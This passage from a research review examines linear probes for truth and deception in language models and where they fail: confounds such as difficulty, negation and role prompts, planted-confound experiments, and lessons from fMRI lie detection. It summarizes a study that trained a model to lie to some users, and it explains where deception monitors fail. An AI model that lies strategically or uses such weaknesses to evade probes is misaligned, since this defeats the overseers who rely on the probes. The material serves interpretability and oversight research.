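Poulis and colleagues then tested what happens as statements take more steps to check. They used nine tasks, six about cities and three about arithmetic:

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Lima is in Peru. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Lima is not in Chile. |
| F2 | Combine two facts | Lima is in Peru and Oslo is in Norway. |
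| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Peru: Lima, Cusco. |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Peru. |
| F5 | Make two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Peru and 1 in Chile. |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (8 + 4) × 3 = 36 |
| A3 | Three operations | (6 × 5) − (8 / 2) = 26 |

Half the statements in each task were false, and the false sums were off by at most 10. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, mostly from layer 25 of 32, but transfer to the harder city tasks was poor in all four models.

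Probes trained on single facts worked well on negated facts, pairs of facts and counts over two cities, but much less well on longer counts. Training on a harder task did not solve this. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five cities, while a probe trained on counts over five reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did much worse on two and even worse on three, and probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

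Yet changing the subject did little harm to transfer when the tasks were simple. The probe trained on one-step sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. These include negated facts, so a probe that detected only familiar pairings of city and country could not have done so well. This suggests that the model has a signal shared by simple facts and simple sums, and that the number of steps limits transfer more than the subject does.

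The failure on five cities is better evidence than the failure on arithmetic with three operations. For the arithmetic, even a probe trained on the task reached only 0.59 under one prompt, so there may have been little for any linear probe to find. The probe trained on five cities scored 0.82, and Poulis and colleagues argue that this rules out inability as the reason for the poor transfer. But a rough count could be enough to score 0.82, since it would show that claims far from the true number are false. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so the number of steps is their only measure of difficulty.

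Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that sentences get longer as tasks get harder. Length is unlikely to separate true from false within a task, because both kinds of statement follow the same template. But it could still cause a transfer failure by moving the hidden states outside the range the probe was trained on. They also varied the list from two to five cities, refitting the probe each time. The AUROC fell at three cities and then barely changed, although the sentences kept getting longer. This suggests that counting is the problem, at least for refitted probes. Testing a fixed probe on simple facts inside long sentences would show how much length matters for transfer.

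The prompt also affected the result. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was correct, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Transfer from two-step arithmetic to the simplest city tasks, which had been weak, rose to 0.96, but transfer to the longer counts stayed poor. A meaningless prefix of the same length changed the directions less and did not produce the same improvement. The model may compute some truth judgements only when it is asked for them.

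### When the signal itself weakens

A probe can also fail on new statements because the information has become harder for any probe to read. Researchers can test for this by training a new probe on the new kind of statement. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did so for ten models and four datasets in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was for the model by its perplexity, which is higher when the words are harder for the model to predict.

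Before Haller and colleagues altered the text, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the text became less predictable, and translation lowered it without raising perplexity. They trained and tested the probes on the same kind of altered text, so a mismatch between training and test statements can't explain these drops. They conclude that the model's knowledge depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training data.

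The alterations may also have made the statements harder for the model to judge. When Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether each statement was true, its answers got worse even faster than the probes did. They found a similar decline on questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark. But the model may answer the original question correctly and still misjudge the altered version. To separate lost knowledge from a lost truth signal, they would need to analyze only the altered statements that the model still judges correctly.

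Haller and colleagues found that negation did not lower the score of their refitted neural-network probe. They infer that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation and that the earlier failure came from the trained probe. But if every statement contains "not", a refitted probe that reads only whether the city and country match can learn that a match means "false" and score just as well. Poulis and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they did not refit their probes, and they found that the early layers do not handle negation correctly.

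### One direction or a sum of several

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied correctness probes on three models and seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar trivia sets but mostly failed to transfer between other sets. The cosine between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes restricted to a few entries of the hidden state used almost entirely different entries for different tasks.

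Neither comparison shows that the probes read different information, as the earlier example of a duplicated entry illustrates. The transfer failures are stronger evidence that they do. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and so did a more flexible network that could apply different probes to different inputs.

For correctness probes, different signs of difficulty could produce this pattern. An obscure name may signal a likely error in trivia, and a long chain of steps may signal one in arithmetic. A probe trained to detect the first sign would not necessarily detect the second. Question-only probes, which can detect only difficulty, also failed to transfer from trivia to multi-step word problems. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports a more extreme case, in which using a direction learned from science questions to choose sentence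 endings was 11 to 27 percentage points less accurate than using the model's own probabilities.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general truth direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer, because a probe trained on one kind of statement may not find it. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did poorly on two kinds of lying: changing an answer to agree with the user, and making true statements after being told to be dishonest, which Ying and colleagues label as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

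A probe trained on that second kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, as we would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. Flipping its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72, so the below-chance result is evidence of a shared signal even though the transfer failed.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They take this as proof that a general direction exists, but a sum of several specific directions could give the same result, as in the two-number example above. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be sums. In a steering test on Llama-8B, most specific directions slightly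 increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

The better test of whether a direction is general is to try it on a kind of statement that was absent from training, where a sum of specific directions would not be expected to work. In Ying and colleagues' study, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of statement works on the other four. This is good evidence that the five kinds share a signal, but that signal may not be truth. Another language model wrote most of the statements, and if it had a habit that made its false statements recognisable, the probe could have relied on that habit across the different kinds.

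Ying and colleagues also report that the similarity between two probes almost perfectly predicts how well they transfer (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). They measure similarity with the formula given earlier for the correlation between two probes' scores. Much of this success is expected, because if a probe trained on the test data separates true from false almost perfectly, any probe with closely matching scores must also do well. The result confirms that the ordinary cosine can mislead, but the similarity would be just as high for two probes that rely on the same confound.

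### Changing one thing at a time

Two datasets usually differ in wording, subject, difficulty and how people wrote the wrong answers, so a probe's failure to transfer between them rarely shows which difference mattered. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated some of these differences in medicine. They took 500 exam questions from the MedQA dataset, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual. They trained probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

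The probe's average AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook questions. It fell by 0.095 when the style changed, by 0.12 on medical questions from another exam collection, MMLU, and by 0.21 on a third collection, MedMCQA. In a separate test, a change of medical specialty lowered AUROC by only 0.03. Since chance is 0.5, the change of style removed about a third of the probe's advantage over chance, and MedMCQA removed about three-quarters, although Mishra and colleagues call the probe largely robust to style.

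Negation was a problem here too. Mishra and colleagues found that some of the probe's most confident errors were rejections of correct sentences containing an explicit negation. They found this by inspecting examples, so the effect can't be compared with the measured drops.

Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format, with the answers fixed, barely changed the AUROC (0.561 before, 0.559 after), so format did not cause the large drop on MedMCQA. The effects of style and specialty were too small to explain the drop, even together. The remaining explanation was how the exam's writers had constructed the questions, most plausibly how tempting they had made the wrong answers.

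More tempting wrong answers also make a question harder, so the models themselves may have been worse at recognising the right answers in MedMCQA. A probe trained on MedQA could score lower on MedMCQA for that reason or because it failed to transfer. The reverse test helps separate the two because it uses the same test questions for both probes. A probe trained on MedMCQA scored 0.607 on MedQA, well below the 0.775 of a probe trained on MedQA. Transfer therefore did fail, but the MedMCQA probe may have learned little that could transfer if the models couldn't judge its training questions.

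### Choosing between the two explanations

When a probe fails to transfer, it may never have detected truth, or the model may encode truth in more than one way. The early-layer failure on negated statements clearly favours the first explanation, because the scores reversed and an obvious signal also reverses with negation. The failure to transfer from two cities to five is less clear, because an AUROC of 0.57 is close to chance and gives little sign of what the probe was detecting. The model might well encode the results differently, since counting over two cities needs only two checks and counting over five needs a running count. But a probe that had learned some feature of the shorter lists would also fail.

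Researchers can tell these explanations apart by breaking the suspected link between truth and difficulty while keeping the original condition. For example, they could take a probe trained on short lists and test it, without retraining, on new short lists in which the model misjudges true statements more often than false ones. If the probe fails on these lists, it was relying on difficulty from the start. If it works on them but fails on longer lists, the more likely explanation is that the model encodes truth differently in longer lists.

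## Planted confounds: experiments where the answer is known

When a probe fails to transfer, researchers have to work out which of several differences between the datasets caused the failure. They can avoid this by planting the confound themselves, because they then know what it is, how strongly it correlates with the target, and which inputs differ only in the confound.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, begins with two scores. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the confound. One score equals T and the other equals T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

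| Target | Confound | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every text with the target above every text without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. Balancing the test set would leave both at 1, because the ranking is perfect for any mix of the four rows. But only the second score changes when the confound changes and the target stays the same.

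### Four confounds and two models

Klein looked for this difference in real probes, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Texts | Target | Confound |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Contains a negation |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Writer mentions themselves |

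For each pair, Klein drew training sets of 2,000 texts in which the confound matched the target 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 50% the two are unrelated. Klein then fitted ten kinds of linear probe at each of seven layers.

To measure how a probe responds to the confound, Klein used edits meant to change nothing else. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, a language model made small changes, such as "doesn't work" to "fails", which removes a negation. The main measure is

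sensitivity = average change in score when only the confound flips / average gap in score between the target classes

A sensitivity of 0 means the edits have no net effect on the score, and a sensitivity of 1 means flipping the confound moves the score as far as changing the target would.

Two language models, one of which had also written the biography and Amazon edits, checked each edit without being told which text was the original. Klein kept an edit only if both found that it left the target unchanged and the text undamaged. This filter removed 59% of the restaurant edits but only 7% of the biography edits. In a check against human labels for restaurant reviews, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% before filtering. The negation edits are less reliable. Two further models flagged 12% to 22% of the accepted ones for changing the opinion or a fact, or for breaking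 the text.

Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. Their median effect was 0.01 to 0.06, so editing alone can't explain most of the larger shifts below.

### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

The next table gives the range of sensitivities among probes trained on data in which the confound and target matched 90% of the time. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

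| Confound | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting only the comments about food in restaurant reviews moved the Qwen probes' "service" score at least halfway to the opposite class. The best of these probes had an AUROC of 0.966, which does not reveal the problem.

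A higher AUROC also doesn't reliably mean that a probe is less sensitive to the confound. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Higher AUROC tended to go with lower sensitivity on restaurant reviews and higher sensitivity on biographies.

A probe can learn to rely on a confound from its training set even when the confound has no natural link to the target. In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is equally common in both. But when Klein tied each to the target equally strongly in training, probes became more sensitive to first-person wording than to negation. A truth probe could likewise come to rely on difficulty even if truth and difficulty are unrelated outside its training set.

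Training on balanced data mostly removed the directional effect. Sensitivity fell to within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and first person, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for food with Qwen. But the food edits still moved the scores of individual reviews, some up and some down. The median absolute shift was 0.25.

### Why balanced training may not be enough

Klein used a simulation to show a second source of sensitivity. Suppose that a hidden state is the sum of T·u, N·v and random noise, where u and v are directions of length 1 with cosine c between them. If the confound matches the target in a share ρ of the training data, the difference between the two class averages is

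w = u + r·v, where r = 2ρ − 1

A probe that uses w as its weights has

sensitivity = (w · v) / (w · u) = (r + c) / (1 + r·c)

When u and v are perpendicular, sensitivity equals r. For matches of 50%, 70% and 90%, r is 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Klein's simulated probes reached a sensitivity of about 0.75 at the 90% match. When the training data are balanced, r is 0 and sensitivity equals c, so balancing doesn't remove the sensitivity that comes from overlap between the two directions. In Klein's simulation with balanced training, greater overlap made the ordinary probes far more sensitive but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

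In the restaurant data, the directions for food and service had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Logistic regression can reduce the problem by tilting its weights away from v, and it picked up much less of the overlap in these data. Probes built from class averages, such as the correctness direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia, can't make this adjustment.

### Choosing a less sensitive probe

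Researchers usually pick the layer and settings with the highest accuracy on development data, which is held out from the training and test data. Klein compared this with picking the probe that has the highest AUROC on cases where target and confound disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. The second method needs labels for the confound but no edited texts. The table gives the chosen probe's sensitivity for Qwen, then Gemma, again after training with a 90% match.

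| Confound | Most accurate | Best where the two disagree | Same, with erasure available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

The second choice lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. In the last column, Klein also allowed probes fitted after linear erasure of the confound, which reduced sensitivity further and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007. With Qwen, though, changing the opinion of the food still moved the service score a third of the way to the other class.

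A high AUROC on the disagreeing cases doesn't by itself show that a probe is valid, because a probe that reads only the confound, with its sign reversed, would get every such case right. AUROC works as a criterion here because the candidates had all learned the target from ordinary training data.

### The same experiment with difficulty

Klein's results show that accuracy can hide a probe's reliance on a confound. Difficulty was not one of the confounds, so the results don't show how much truth or correctness probes rely on it.

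A version for statement-truth probes could use arithmetic. Changing "30 + 20 = 50" to "37 + 18 = 55" makes a true statement harder to judge but keeps it true, and changing "30 + 20 = 60" to "37 + 18 = 65" makes a false statement harder but keeps it false. Swapping the numbers, as in "20 + 30 = 50", would serve as a placebo. Researchers would ask the model to judge each version many times and keep the edits that clearly lower its success rate. These edits would be easier to check than edits to a restaurant review, since the truth of a sum is certain and the success rate is measurable. Researchers would then train probes on sets in which true statements are the easy ones 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

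A harder statement may also weaken the model's truth signal, which is a different effect. Suppose a probe gives true statements a score of +1 and false ones −1, and both effects have the same size:

| Effect of making a statement harder | Change for true statements | Change for false statements | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads difficulty as a sign of falsehood | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Truth signal weakens | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

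Researchers should therefore report the changes for true and false statements separately. The average absolute change would be 0.4 in both cases.

Editing doesn't work as well for correctness probes, because the model has to generate a new answer to each edited question. But researchers could sample many answers and choose which ones to train on. One training set would take most of its right answers from easy questions and most of its wrong ones from hard questions. Another would draw both right and wrong answers equally from easy and hard questions. Training a probe on each set and testing both on right and wrong answers to the same question would show how much worse the first probe did because it had learned difficulty.

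### A confound that always matches the target

Klein's strongest match was 90%, while *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a match of 100%. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so training a probe only on those conversations gives it no basis for distinguishing the two.

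Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000, so the model had not lost the true value. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the value from the prompt. But the result is enough to show that a model can retain the true value even when a truth probe scores below chance.

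When two readings match the training labels equally well, small changes in the fit may determine which one the probe tracks. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that Jayabahu refitted on allies scored 0.080 on rivals, while an unchanged probe from another prompt scored 0.986. Both had classified the ally conversations perfectly. The same ambiguity would arise for a truth probe if every true statement in its training set were easy and every false one hard.

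### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Researchers can also plant the target and hold difficulty fixed. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They gave a model each problem with an earlier step already answered, either correctly or with an inserted error such as a result ten times too large. The question is the same in both versions, so a probe can't distinguish them by the question's difficulty.

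Goel and colleagues used linear probes to detect the errors in four models, one of which they tested in two modes, and got AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. When they left one of five error types out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. They also report that a probe on the last token scores exactly 0.5 before the first layer, and conclude that the signal comes from the model's computation. That check shows little, because the wrong number appears earlier in the text and the last token is identical in both versions.

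The same probes could not predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. They had learned to detect errors, and every case in this test contained one, so they may have scored every case near the maximum. The hidden states could still hold information about failure, but to find out, Goel and colleagues would have to train a probe on the failures themselves.

Their definition of failure is another weakness. It counts a case as a failure only if the model solved the problem without the error but not with it. Even without an error, the models in their standard modes solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so most of the "non-failures" would be problems the model couldn't solve anyway, rather than ones where it recovered from the error.

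Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the corrupted step whenever the probe detected an error. The probe then flagged an error in 32% to 39% of cases, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. They take this as evidence that the signal may not cause wrong answers. But the inserted errors had typically lowered the standard models' accuracy by only a few percentage points, so removing them could not have raised it much.

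### A toy world with one source of truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) controlled all of the model's training data. They argue that ordinary text mixes truth with style, topic and word frequency, so a probe may detect any of these. Their main experiments instead use sequences of four symbols: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes are correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. The sequences draw on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and they have no differences in style that could reveal which are true.

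Ravfogel and colleagues trained and tested their probes on equal numbers of true and false sequences. Their one-layer model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500, and did so abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute for the second subject whenever the first pair was false.

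The model gains from this because the first pair indicates whether the second will match what the model has memorized. With very many attributes, the reduction in loss per prediction equals the entropy of the split between true and false sequences. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are, yet the signal emerged even in the 99% case. So a linear truth signal can arise without stylistic cues.

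The toy world doesn't separate truth from familiarity, however, because Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that usually follows a subject. With these settings, a subject's true attribute follows it about 50,000 times as often as any particular false one.

Difficulty is also confounded with truth. A model that has memorised the pairs can predict the second attribute with certainty after a true first pair, but after a false one the attribute is random and the best guess has a 1 in 512 chance of being right. A probe on the second subject could therefore separate true from false sequences perfectly by reading how predictable the next symbol is. To separate difficulty from truth, researchers could follow some true pairs with a random attribute and some false pairs with a correct one, while keeping enough of the original link that tracking truth still improves the model's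 predictions.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Klein's edits show which features of the text affect a probe's score. Testing whether the model uses the same information requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, after telling the model to answer true/false questions incorrectly. They broke the hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights and by how strongly small changes in it affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

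Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The first figure is less surprising because Tiwari and colleagues had selected those features partly for their effect on the answer. A fairer comparison uses features chosen by how much they contribute to the probe's score, taking into account how active they are. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, so the model did use some of what the probe read, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which part.

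In other settings too, the information a probe can read from a model doesn't always match the information the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that models trained on nested brackets encode several readable facts about the nesting, which differ in their causal roles. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear probe worked on Gemma but steering did not. Conversely, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf in which adding a vector changed the model's output in 5 of 72 cases where three decoders had all failed to read the answer.

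The relation can also change during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small models. Probes usually improved steadily, but the sensitivity of the models' predictions to the same directions often peaked early and then fell, and for some concepts rose again later.

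Research on logical validity gives a reason to check whether a model uses a confound before removing it. An argument can be valid even though its conclusion is absurd. For example, if all birds are made of glass and a sparrow is a bird, then a sparrow is made of glass. Klein cites Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests representations of validity, as part of the work showing that a probe can be accurate without reflecting what a model uses. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found a case in which models do use the confound, which here is plausibility. Validity and plausibility were both linearly readable, along similar directions, and steering towards plausibility biased the models' judgements of validity. Plausibility biased all ten models to some extent when they answered directly, and the bias was generally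 smaller when they reasoned step by step.

If a model confuses validity with plausibility, a probe that does the same may track the model's judgement accurately even though it tracks validity poorly. Erasing plausibility would then make the probe track that judgement less accurately. The same could be true of difficulty, if a model tends to reject statements that are hard for it to check. Researchers could test this with the arithmetic edits above, by comparing how far each edit moves the probe's score with how far it moves the model's true/false answers. If harder sums make the model answer "false" more often, a probe for the model's judgement should also shift towards "false", but if only the probe's score shifts, difficulty is confounding the probe.

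## Lie detection: effort, selfishness and role-play as confounds

Both fields have tried to detect lies. A confound can do more harm here than in research on task rules, because people may act on the result. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) reports that companies had marketed brain scans for screening employees and that at least three US courts had been asked to admit them as evidence. An AI developer might similarly rely on a probe to decide whether to trust a model's answers.

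### Three things a lie detector might detect

A "lie detector" could detect that a statement is false, that the speaker believes it to be false, or that the speaker intends to mislead. These usually go together, but they can come apart:

| | False | Believed false | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| False line spoken by an actor | Yes | Yes | No |
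| True statement to someone expected to disbelieve it | No | No | Yes |

*fMRI and Lie Detection* (MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, 2016) describes an experiment in which brain activity was similar whether people recognised a face or wrongly believed they had seen it before. A scan may therefore show what a witness believes without showing what happened.

*The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* covers the last row of the table, counting a true message as deception if the sender expects the receiver not to follow it. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020) replicated that experiment in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*. An intention to deceive raised activity in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction, whether the message was false or true. But this junction also helps people work out what others are thinking,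 which honest persuasion can require too.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a language model's intent matters most for safety and is the hardest to label. The paper considers detecting known falsehoods instead, and suggests that this would catch all strategic deception, because deceiving requires the ability to state a known falsehood. But a falsehood detector would miss cases where a model misleads with a true statement or by leaving something out.

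Even labelling a model's beliefs is difficult. Researchers often take a model's belief to be whatever it says when it has no reason to lie, and assume it still believes this when they test it for lying. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They suggest the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake.

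### Why lying usually takes effort

A person telling the truth can report what comes to mind, but a liar has to invent an alternative, keep both versions in mind and hold back the true one. These extra steps take time, so lies tend to be slower, and reaction time can be confounded with lying just as it was with task rules.

Farah and colleagues combined 28 comparisons of lying with truth-telling from 23 fMRI studies. Lying was associated with more activity in several frontal and parietal regions and in the anterior insula, though no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. They note that these regions also support attention, memory and executive function (the control of one's own thoughts and actions). Some of the regions are part of the multiple demand network, which is sensitive to effort.

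Lying is not always harder than telling the truth. Farah and colleagues cite a case in which truthful answers demanded at least as much of these processes as lies did, and a detector that responds to effort would flag such answers as lies.

Many of the experiments had simpler confounds too. In a typical design, people choose a number and then, in the scanner, deny having chosen it. The chosen number is the only one they lie about, but it is also the one they remember best. Hakun and colleagues scanned three people who looked at the numbers without answering any questions. In all three, the chosen number still produced more frontal and parietal activity than the others.

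Two analyses of another dataset identified individual lies with 78% and 88% accuracy. But people in that experiment pressed the button associated with telling the truth much less often than the other button, so the classifiers could have been detecting the rare button press.

### A deception decoder that also detected selfishness

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested whether a decoder trained on lies detects something other than lying. Participants in the scanner saw two ways of dividing money, one better for them and the other better for a partner. The partner had to choose between the options without seeing the amounts, so the participant sent a recommendation.

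In the deception game, participants sent either "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the reverse, so recommending the selfish option meant lying. In the control game, participants sent either "I prefer that you choose option A" or the same message for B. The payoffs were the same, but recommending the selfish option was no longer a lie. Participants learned that partners usually followed the advice, so they could expect a false message to mislead.

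Participants recommended the selfish option 54.6% of the time when it required a lie and 61.9% of the time when it did not. Lee and colleagues excluded seven of the 40 participants because they nearly always made the same choice in at least one game. They then trained a decoder on the deception game, holding out one person at a time, and also tested it, unchanged, on the control game:

| Test | Deception game: lie or truth | Control game: selfish or generous |
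|---|---|---|
| Average scan for each kind of choice (accuracy) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Individual choices (AUROC) | 0.566 | 0.554 |

The differences between the games were not statistically significant. The decoder also performed at chance when distinguishing lies in the first game from selfish choices in the second.

Training across people did not prevent this problem, because every lie in this game was also the selfish choice, whoever told it. Other evidence suggests that selfish motives can be read from brain activity. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, used patterns in medial prefrontal cortex to estimate how selfish people's motives were when they told lies that benefited both sides.

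Lee and colleagues' remedy, dual-goal tuning, changes the decoder's weights. Let b be the original weights and c a list of how strongly each voxel varies with selfishness in the control game. The new weights are

b_new = b − λ · (c · b / c · c) · c

where λ sets the size of the correction. Researchers choose it so that the decoder no longer predicts selfishness in people it was not trained on.

For example, suppose voxel 1 rises by 1 for a lie and by 1 for a selfish choice, while voxel 2 rises by 1 for a selfish choice only. Lies in the deception game are always selfish, so they raise the voxels by 2 and 1, and a simple decoder has weights b = (2, 1). In the control game, selfishness raises both voxels by 1, so c = (1, 1). With λ = 1, the new weights are (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The decoder now subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, so selfishness no longer affects its output but lying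 still does. Discarding every voxel that responds to selfishness would have removed both voxels.

In the real data, the corrected decoder still detected individual lies with an AUROC of 0.560. Its correlation with selfishness in the control game fell from 0.084 to about zero, and it distinguished lies from selfish choices with an AUROC of 0.533. Decoders corrected in three other ways, including by discarding voxels, failed to distinguish the two. Signals in the superior frontal gyrus remained after the correction, but those at the back of the left visual cortex did not.

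This is evidence of a signal beyond selfishness, but the signal is very weak and may not be specific to deception. Only the deception game required people to state a falsehood, so the control game could not account for the effort of doing so. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining signal may reflect working memory or the effort of holding back the truth, and they suggest control games that vary these demands.

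Effort may also make some people more honest and others less. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which cognitive control increased honesty in cheaters and cheating in honest people. Their decoder used the same weights for everyone, so it would partly miss this kind of effort.

Probe researchers could apply dual-goal tuning to difficulty by using c to record how each entry of the hidden state varies with a difficulty score. Setting λ = 1 would then remove the correlation between the probe's score and difficulty in the data used to calculate c. As with LEACE, random error in the difficulty scores would matter little in a large dataset.

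### What deception probes learn from

Many deception probes use instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular version by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same factual statement after both prompts as the model's reply. They leave out the last five tokens so the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true.

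This design controls the topic, wording and length of the reply, and the model doesn't have to compose anything. But the "deceptive" examples need not contain a lie. Only the instruction differs between the two classes, so the probe may learn any effect the instruction has on the hidden states, including getting the model to adopt a role.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive. But changing a prompt can change the role, tone and setting as well as the intent, so the figures don't show which of these a probe detects.

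In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about faulty software before two crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that models wrote about factual questions. The best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, while those on models with 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance. Arguing for a wrong answer may take more effort than arguing for a right one, and it probably produces different wording, so a text-only baseline would be a useful comparison.

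A third approach contrasts deceptive roles with honest ones. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses deceptive roles such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and honest roles such as a whistleblower and an archivist. These characters would differ in manner and vocabulary as well as honesty. The deceptive ones also mostly mislead by withholding information, so a probe trained on them may not detect false statements.

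### Testing the probes on role-play

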